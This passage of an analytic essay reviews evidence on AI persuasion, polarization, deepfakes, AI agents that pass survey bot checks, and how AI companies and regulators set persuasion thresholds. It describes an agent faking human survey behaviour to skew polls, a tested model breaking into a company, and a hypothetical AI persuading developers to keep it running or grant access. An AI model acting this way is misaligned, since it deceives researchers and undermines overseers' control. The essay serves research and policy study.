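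In another experiment, Facebook spent three months showing some users less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, report that such content fell from 54% to 36% of what these users saw. Among 23,377 participants, the change had no measurable effect on affective polarization or seven other political outcomes, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they caution that an increase might have a larger effect.

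In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered some users $150 to deactivate their account for the six weeks before the vote, and a control group $25 to do so for one week. Leaving either platform had effects close to zero on affective polarization, disagreement about issues, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate. It mainly made people less politically active online.

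These results do not settle whether Facebook polarizes people. SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn’t budge* reports that Allcott and Gentzkow found evidence that it does in a smaller study before the 2018 midterms. Gentzkow suggests that people may be so aware of politics during a presidential election that Facebook adds little. If so, the effect depends on the timing of elections, and an estimate from one year may not apply to the next.

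Spillover is a bigger limitation, because a participant who left Facebook still had friends who used it and still read newspapers whose editors followed it. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing the platform for many people at once could change how people get information and what the media cover. Their near-zero results are for one person leaving while everyone else stays, so Facebook could still have a large effect on the country as a whole.

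### A week with fewer hostile posts

A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 American users install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded, so the researchers did not need the company's help. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, appeared in *Science* in 2025.

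A language model scored each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. For seven days in the summer of 2024, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut exposure by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%.

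Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters than their control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with at least three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the effect could not keep accumulating every week, because two degrees a week would exceed the thermometer's full range within a year. The final survey was the day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted. Participants also reported feeling less angry and sad while using the calmer feed, but that difference was no longer detectable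 in the final survey.

The Facebook and X results are less contradictory than they look. The X extension removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts, which had made up about 11% of what participants saw, whereas reducing like-minded sources on Facebook lowered uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of views. The effects may also be similar in size. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, the shift on X is about 0.1 standard deviations, just below the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could rule out.

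These experiments all changed which human posts people saw, and there is less evidence on arguments written by AI. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, about 3,300 people in Britain and the United States read a language model's counterarguments to their views. Affective polarization was lower when the argument was attributed to a supporter of the participant's own party than when it was attributed to an opponent or someone with no party. No other feature of the arguments affected polarization, and this result was weaker after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The ordinary chatbot conversations in *DeliberationBench*, described earlier, did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

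### Calling real evidence fake

AI could reduce trust without persuading anyone of anything in particular. One possible route is the liar's dividend, the gain to someone who escapes blame by calling genuine evidence fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments on this effect with over 15,000 American adults, using four real scandals. Participants read about a politician's scandal or watched it on video. Some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation or a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

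When used in response to written reports, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people unwilling to support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. False claims also worked better than staying silent or apologizing. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable toward the politician.

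The false claims had no detectable effect against video in three out of four tests. This matters for estimating AI's contribution because worry about deepfakes inspired the idea of the liar's dividend. The dividend that Schiff and colleagues measured came mostly from denying written reports, which politicians could do long before AI.

The video result may be out of date. The researchers finished before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence, and Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* suggests that claims against video might work better as awareness of deepfakes grows. The one successful claim against video came in November 2022, when only 8% of participants had not heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in February 2021. But that experiment also took place just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger, so greater awareness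 is only one possible explanation.

None of this detectably reduced trust in the media, but only 23% to 33% of people in the control groups trusted the media, so trust had limited room to fall. Participants also saw at most two false claims. The researchers recommend testing repeated exposure, which is closer to what voters experience.

### Harm from fakes and harm from alarm

A deepfake can lower trust in news even if few people believe it. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more of them uncertain than deceived, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less.

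Warnings about deepfakes can do harm too. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) told people that deepfakes exist and then tested them on real and fake videos. The warning made people more likely to dismiss real videos and no better at spotting fakes. Schiff and colleagues mention a far more serious case in Gabon, where a video of the president looking healthy was alleged to be a deepfake. Such an allegation can do damage whether or not the video is real, and this one helped to spur an attempted coup.

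Suspicion of chatbots has a similar drawback. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who believed ChatGPT was politically biased against their side were harder to talk out of misconceptions. The AI literacy warnings described earlier would help protect people from dishonest chatbots, but they could also make honest ones less useful unless they helped people tell which were honest.

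The distinction affects which policies a risk estimate would support. Suppose trust in news fell by three points, one because of fakes and two because of reports about fakes. Removing every fake would recover one point at first, while a more prominent warning campaign might lower trust further. An exaggerated estimate of AI's power over voters could itself reduce trust if it convinced people that elections were no longer fair.

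### Is lost trust worse than lost votes?

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, considers damage to trust in institutions a greater danger than swung elections. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he argues that AI is unlikely to change many votes soon. But governments, parties and news organizations are adopting AI when trust in them is already low or falling in many countries. The public mostly dislikes their use of AI and expects it to make these institutions worse. Simon argues that if people come to believe AI has corrupted journalism or elections, democracy becomes more fragile, even if the belief is largely false.

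Parts of this argument are well supported. The evidence in earlier sections mostly points to small effects on votes, and the deepfake warnings show that alarm can do damage without fakes. Simon's mechanism also doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. A tax office trying to help people could lose their confidence if its poorly tested chatbot gave wrong answers.

The step from disliking AI to distrusting institutions is much weaker. A reader can object to AI in newsrooms generally and still trust the newspaper they have read for twenty years. Experiments that measured trust have mostly found no change. False claims of fakery did not reduce trust in the media, and leaving Facebook did not alter belief in the election's legitimacy. But these experiments tested other causes over short periods, so they are only indirect evidence against Simon. A newspaper could test the argument more directly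 by telling a random half of its readers how it uses AI and asking all of them about trust some months later, though this would miss any effect on the reputation of newspapers as a whole.

Simon's comparison between trust and votes is a judgement that no experiment could confirm by itself. The previous section could put a range on the number of votes AI might switch, but no similar range exists for trust, and nobody has agreed how large a drop in public trust would be as bad as one wrongly decided election. Simon also argues that AI persuasion matters less than elected leaders who violate the rule of law. Their conduct is likely to lower trust as well, and polls would show only the combined decline.

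### Conversations that correct and mediate

AI might also improve matters. As described earlier, chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Many of these theories accuse governments, scientists or election officials of secret crimes, so talking someone out of one could restore some trust in those institutions, although people who believe a theory less don't necessarily trust institutions more. Simon adds that chatbots have reduced concerns about HPV vaccination and strengthened support for climate action.

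Other systems help groups find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained an AI mediator that read the opinions of people who disagreed about a political question and drafted a statement they might all accept. The group criticized the draft, and the AI revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together afterwards. But the participants had agreed to a calm discussion, which the angriest partisans might refuse, and agreeing on a statement doesn't necessarily make people like each other more.

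Correcting false impressions of opponents may reduce hostility more directly. In the Brazilian study, telling people the other side's actual position on a controversial policy reduced affective polarization by up to 6.7 points on a thermometer scale. A chatbot could give people the same correction, though a slanted one could instead tell them that opponents hold worse positions than they do.

AI can make people warmer or colder towards their political opponents, and nobody can say whether the total effect is good or bad. Suppose one person in ten has conversations with AI that make them three degrees warmer towards opponents, and half the population sees AI-made attacks that make them half a degree colder. The average change is 0.3 degrees of warming minus 0.25 of cooling, a net warming of 0.05 degrees. If the attacks reached 70% of people instead, the result would be a net cooling of 0.05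 degrees. These numbers are invented, but nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones, and a small error in any of them would reverse the conclusion.

### Surveys that machines can answer

Researchers track trust and polarization with surveys, which AI can now fill in. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that posed as a survey participant with an assigned age, income, education and party. It imitated mouse movements, made typing errors and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard questions meant to catch inattentive people and bots. It also usually declined tasks that would have revealed superhuman knowledge, such as reciting the US Constitution.

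Someone could use such agents to distort a poll. When Westwood instructed the agent to favour one party, it still reported its assigned party but gave slanted answers about the president and the next election. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, averaging about 1,600 respondents each, between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. This calculation assumes that an attacker could get the agents into the sample, which is easiest where anyone can sign up. Westwood thinks surveys that select people by postal address or random telephone number are probably immune.

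Critics accept that the agent can complete a survey but doubt that many agents are doing so. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that it would also have to build up a credible account history on a survey platform without the company noticing. They object that Westwood withheld the code, so others cannot check the results. Two of the five critics have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. A Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, found likely AI text in under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

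*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate so far of how common AI agents are among online survey respondents. The researchers gave 12 detection tests to several AI agents and, as a baseline, to 211 people in person. They kept the five tests that best separated the two groups, including typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. They then ran the same survey on seven platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each.

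| Respondents | Share failing at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers, and some agents might have escaped detection, so these are not exact shares of AI agents. The tests caught every agent whose designers had not seen the survey, unless a human helped it. An agent whose designer knew all the tests was never caught, but each run cost $6.23 to earn a fee of $1. Undetectable fraud is therefore unprofitable for people who fill in surveys for money, but a total cost of about $324 would hardly deter a government that wanted to shift a poll with 52 fake respondents.

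Prolific's failure rate matters to the whole field because many of the persuasion experiments described earlier recruited there. Among 200 Prolific respondents, the rate was not statistically distinguishable from that of people tested in person. Even a few agents could distort an average, since Westwood's agent usually inferred an experiment's purpose and might give the answers researchers hoped for. If 4% of participants were agents that moved 50 points towards a chatbot's position, and real people moved nine, the measured average would be 10.6 points.

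Contamination could also create a false trend. Suppose a constant 30% of people trust their government, while the share of AI agents in a survey grows from 2% to 10% over five years. If 80% of the agents report trust, the survey will show trust rising from 31% to 35%. Fraud has already produced an apparent change of that size. In 2025, the Bible Society reported that monthly church attendance in England and Wales had risen from 8% to 12% since 2018. The society withdrew the report after the polling company YouGov found fraudulent answers in the data, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. YouGov has not blamed AI for these answers. NatCen's *No revival in sight* found that church attendance in Britain was still below its pre-pandemic level.

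Survey questions about AI may be especially vulnerable. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, Mechanical Turk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a detection test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer distinguishable from the in-person average. Without this step, the survey would have made the public seem much more accepting of this use of AI than it is.

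## How developers and regulators treat a partly measurable risk

AI companies release new models every few months, so they can't wait until researchers know how much AI persuasion affects elections or public trust. Several have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company commits to extra safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

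### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. OpenAI reasoned that people normally need a lot of effort to make strongly persuasive material, but a model could produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness with almost no effort. The company therefore graded models by the level of human persuasion they could match.

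| Level | Persuasive ability | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible impact |
| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a typical person | Help for campaigns and scams, like a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their own interest | A weapon for controlling nation-states and interfering with democracy |

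OpenAI committed to releasing a model only if its risk was rated medium or below with safeguards in place, so a high rating for persuasion would have blocked the release.

Researchers can test the medium level by randomly assigning people to talk with a model or a human. In the typed conversations described earlier, AI moved opinions further than professional canvassers did, which puts it above a typical person. The high level is much harder to test. No experiment has measured the effect of a "country-wide change agent". Such a person's influence depends heavily on an audience, and tests of single conversations don't include one. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative.

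### Five criteria

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. It still tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but OpenAI decided that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI did not say which criteria they fail, so the last column of the table is an analysis, not OpenAI's reasoning.

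| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion might fare |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway from the capability to severe harm | Probably passes, because the pathway from a conversation to an election result is easy to describe |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Probably fails, because existing tests track changes of opinion and small actions |
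| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Depends on whether political damage counts |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost | Unclear, because propaganda is old but millions of cheap private conversations are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Mostly fails, because the effects build up gradually and often fade |

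OpenAI probably excluded persuasion mainly because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. The sentence that excludes persuasion refers to that definition. OpenAI also created a list of "Research Categories" for risks that need more study before they can be measured rigorously, and moved nuclear weapons there. Persuasion would have belonged on that list too if measurement had been the only problem.

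OpenAI does not seem to apply the measurability criterion very strictly. It tracks AI self-improvement, even though it describes the possible consequences as "hard-to-predict". The link between a score on a research test and thousands of deaths is at least as uncertain as the link between a chatbot conversation and an election.

Some harms from persuasion can be measured in deaths or dollars. Suppose a campaign talks 500,000 older people out of a vaccine during an epidemic, and going without it raises each person's risk of dying by half a percentage point. About 2,500 more people would die, enough for the harm to count as severe.

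Harm done through elections is hard to measure in these units. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so a president whose policies cost 1% of output would do $300 billion of damage annually. Economists could argue for decades about whether the policies had that effect, and the president's supporters might see no damage. The definition also leaves out the wrong done to voters when deception decides an election, which is a wrong even if the winner governs well.

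The fifth criterion is easier to dispute. Most effects on attitudes fade, and Romania reran its presidential election. But courts rarely annul elections, and a government that wins through manipulation can appoint judges or start a war long before the next vote.

### What OpenAI does instead

OpenAI handles persuasion through other policies. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three: the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse. The company also supports technical standards and state laws for recording where digital content came from.

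The investigations start only after a model's release and cannot cover models that operators run on their own computers. Records of origin can help people identify a fake video, but they will probably help less against a chatbot, since people in one experiment were just as persuaded when the chatbot introduced itself as an AI.

Fortune (2025) reports that some safety experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, while others were worried. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds the case for dropping persuasion unconvincing. He accepts that many persuasion risks need a response from society as a whole, but argues that this does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He points to the company's earlier description of a critical-risk model as one that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests.

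The critics have a good case for listing persuasion as a Research Category, even if it doesn't meet the criteria for tracking. That would have committed OpenAI to developing scenarios and better tests, and to sharing summaries of the results where feasible. Parts of the old persuasion category are on that list, but political persuasion is not. The list includes models that deceive their overseers, and models that can carry out long operations on their own, such as cyberattacks, using social engineering (tricking people into helping) where necessary.

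In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework again, after early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, adds that another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's announcement concerns monitoring, alignment and security, and does not mention persuasion. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 17 November, still covers the three tracked categories of 2025.

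### DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) labels its version of the threshold "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in certain high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to result in severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI.

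For a model that reaches the threshold, DeepMind would develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that releasing the model is acceptable. It would also protect the model against theft, but advises against very costly protection. It thinks that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society has workable defences.

These reasons are close to OpenAI's fifth criterion. DeepMind treats slow and repairable harm as a reason for lighter safeguards, while under OpenAI's criteria it is a reason not to track the risk at all. The two companies therefore disagree partly about what a framework is for. A company that wants to concentrate on sudden catastrophes has some reason to leave persuasion out, but its framework will then miss harm that accumulates over several elections.

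In April 2026, DeepMind updated its framework with lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that might undermine human control, but not manipulation. A model that could swing a few local elections might therefore stay below every threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test for manipulation that resembles the DeepMind experiments discussed earlier. In the test, 610 people either read flashcards or talked with a chatbot that could use manipulative tactics.

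The researchers summarized the results as odds ratios. Suppose 40 in 100 people change their minds after talking with the chatbot and 30 in 100 do so after reading the cards. The odds are 40 to 60 in the first group and 30 to 70 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.6. This ratio measures how much more persuasive the chatbot is than the cards, but it does not measure harm.

Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than the cards on most measures, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. DeepMind concluded that neither model was near the company's alert threshold, a lower level meant to give early warning. It did not state in the text of the report what odds ratio would reach that threshold.

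A test of this size can easily miss a real difference between models. If 421 people talked with each model and about 40% changed their minds, the difference would have a margin of error of 6.6 percentage points. Five successive increases of three points could each go undetected, even though they add up to 15 points. Comparing every model with the same flashcards avoids this problem, because the gap between the models and the flashcards would grow with each increase.

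Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate. This had little bearing on the threshold, which depends mainly on how well manipulation works. Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and damage to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful replies. This result is evidence of what the model will write, which matters for safeguards, but not of how persuasive it could be.

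### Shanghai's yellow line

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, reached a more worrying conclusion. Its report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven kinds of risk, including persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, and one past the red line should not be developed or released further.

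In the laboratory's tests of how far models could shift opinions, most models crossed the yellow line and none crossed the red one. DeepMind also found its models effective at influencing people, but did not consider them close to triggering an alert. The two organizations tested different models in different ways, so their results are not directly comparable, but much of the disagreement seems to come from where they drew their lines. Neither line is set at a level where anyone has observed harm to society.

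### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts, including Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

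The chapter names four risks that every company must assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a research organization that evaluates AI models, repeats the Code's definition of harmful manipulation. The definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers in high-stakes positions.

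According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires companies to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and repeat the process with more safeguards if it is not. The Code accepts quantitative, semi-quantitative and qualitative estimates. A company could give the probability as a percentage and the damage in euros, or call the risk "moderate".

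Measure 4.1, on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, is stricter. It requires companies to define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For less common risks, a company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four named risks, which include manipulation. So a company may describe the risk of manipulation in a single word, but it must also specify a test result that would change its assessment.

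OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how the company complies with this Code and with Californian law, shows how hard that is. It lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among OpenAI's systemic risks. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for the other three risks it names (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control), but is still "in the early stages" of working out an approach to manipulation. The summary sets out three risk tiers for each of these three and none for manipulation. The unpublished framework may contain one, since the summary refers to "this risk tier" as subject to further research.

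OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better than testing before release. This is reasonable for influence operations, because investigators can see what operators do, while a test can't predict who will become an operator. The argument is less convincing for a model with unusual persuasive power, because monitoring would detect the problem only after people had started using the model.

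The law has nevertheless led companies to address manipulation in their documents again. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* observed that no company's framework then covered all four risks comprehensively, and that Anthropic's did not address manipulation at all. Anthropic introduced a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to comply with California's law. Manipulation was not on its list of risks at the time, but Anthropic now says that the framework assesses harmful manipulation.

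Whether a law covers persuasion can depend on the units it uses to define harm. California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's, but gradual influence on an election would still seldom qualify, because it is not a single incident and does not kill anyone. The EU's definition includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so manipulation can count without a damage figure or a death toll.

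### From a test score to a harm

Defining a measurable tier for persuasion is easier than justifying its threshold. A company might decide, for example, that a model reaches the tier if it moves people more than ten points on a 100-point scale in a standard conversation. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o would have fallen below that threshold and the March 2025 version above it.

The example tier for cyberattacks in METR's template is clearer. A model reaches that tier if it succeeds half of the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. If such a model costs no more than an expert, an attacker can replace staff with it, and one attacker may be enough to shut down a hospital.

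A single capable user can do great damage with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, so the model's ability is a large part of the risk. Influencing an election usually requires reaching many people, and reach depends on the company's customers and on what its chatbot brings up. A threshold based on ability alone can therefore rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose one company's chatbot moves people 12 points and argues politics with one million of them, while another's moves people eight points and argues politics with 500 million. Only the first exceeds a ten-point threshold, but the second produces over 300 times as much total movement.

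A threshold based on opinions could also miss the chatbots that are best at getting people to act, as the petition experiments showed.

Frameworks could account for how many people a model reaches. DeepMind already considers the size of a release when it judges the remaining risk, and METR's template includes the number of users among the things a company should examine. A threshold could combine a tested effect with the number of people who discuss politics with the model, and the company would have to test again if either rose sharply. Unlike a laboratory score, this combined measure would rise before an election, as more people discussed politics with the model.

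A capability threshold is still useful as a trigger for more investigation. Using one doesn't require agreement about how bad a swung election would be, and a company can check it before release. But a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe. DeepMind's framework treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk. That inference is reasonable for weapons but doubtful for a slightly slanted chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

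### If AI became overwhelmingly persuasive

Some people worry about persuasion far stronger than any experiment has found. OpenAI's 2023 definition of "critical" risk describes a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Whoever controlled such a model could gain power over governments. A model with goals of its own might also persuade its developers to give it more access or to leave it running.

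The main reason for expecting small effects, limited reach, does not apply to this argument, because someone who wants to take over a government or an AI laboratory may need to persuade only a few dozen people. The Code's definition includes decision-makers in high-stakes positions for much the same reason.

The damage might also be impossible to undo. Societies normally recover from bad decisions because people notice the results and change their minds. People influenced by a very persuasive AI might sincerely want to keep it in charge, so they would not want to use the elections or off-switches that could remove it. If so, extreme persuasion meets OpenAI's fifth criterion more clearly than many of the risks the company does track.

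Sceptics can reply that nothing measured so far resembles this. In the largest survey experiment, a chatbot's effect rose by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. At that rate, raising the effect from 12 points to 50 would take almost 24 tenfold increases, which would require far more computing power than anyone could build.

People also have defences that laboratory studies remove. They can end the conversation, ask a colleague or consult another AI, and important decisions usually require several people to agree. DeepMind makes a milder version of this argument when it cites the slow pace of harm and existing social defences as reasons against costly security measures.

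The reply is strong against the idea that bigger models will automatically become irresistible, but weaker against other routes to overwhelming persuasion. Changes in post-training have already made more difference than model size, and no experiment has tested a relationship that lasts for years. Social defences may also weaken if the colleague and the second AI both get their information from the same model. The evidence makes overwhelming persuasion look unlikely in the near future, but it does not provide a probability.

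Average effects are also the wrong thing to measure here. A model that left most people unmoved but could completely control one person in 300 would have a tiny average effect and still be very dangerous if it could find those people. Suppose a company tested 610 participants and none of them gave in. A standard rule for such cases puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about three divided by the number of people tested:

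3 ÷ 610 ≈ 0.5%

Half a per cent of a million government employees is 5,000 people. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the company would need to test about 30,000 participants without a single success. Ethics rules would also limit how harmful the requested act could be.

### Scenarios and expert judgement

Where data are lacking, analysts can still describe a specific scenario and ask experts to estimate its parts. DeepMind does this for risks other than persuasion. It studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases. Specialists then estimated what each phase had cost and how much AI might reduce that cost. For biological and similar weapons, DeepMind used case studies and expert surveys to estimate the harm in different scenarios. It calls those estimates highly uncertain but uses them to decide which scenarios deserve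 the most attention.

For manipulation, DeepMind used expert judgement more narrowly. Its own experts chose the high-risk subjects in which severe harm seemed most likely, and the company concentrated on those. The report does not estimate the probability or size of any of these harms.

The cyber method could work for influence operations too. An analyst could take a known campaign and estimate what the operators spent on writers, fake accounts and paid promotion. If writing made up 20% of the budget and AI cut that cost by 90%, the campaign would cost 18% less. If the same AI could also hold convincing private conversations, the analyst would need a second scenario, because the old campaign had nothing comparable. Neither calculation would measure how many people changed their minds, but both would identify the costs that matter.

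Experts disagree widely about persuasion. Chen and colleagues found this disagreement even about advertising, a familiar method with decades of research behind it, so estimates about future AI systems should vary even more.

How an analyst combines such answers can decide whether a regulator accepts the risk. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI manipulation will cause a severe political harm within ten years, and they answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The average is 5.3%, mostly because of one expert, while the median is 1%. A regulator with a 2% limit would reject the risk if given the average and accept it if given the median. The regulator should therefore see all five answers and the reasons for them, especially for the 20% estimate.

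Experts can earn some trust by forecasting outcomes that will soon be known. A panel could predict what share of voters will ask a chatbot about the next election, or how far a new model will shift people's views in a standard test, and analysts could give more weight to the members who did well. A good record on these questions would be weaker evidence that someone can judge how close a democracy is to breaking down, since that judgement may never be clearly proved right or wrong.
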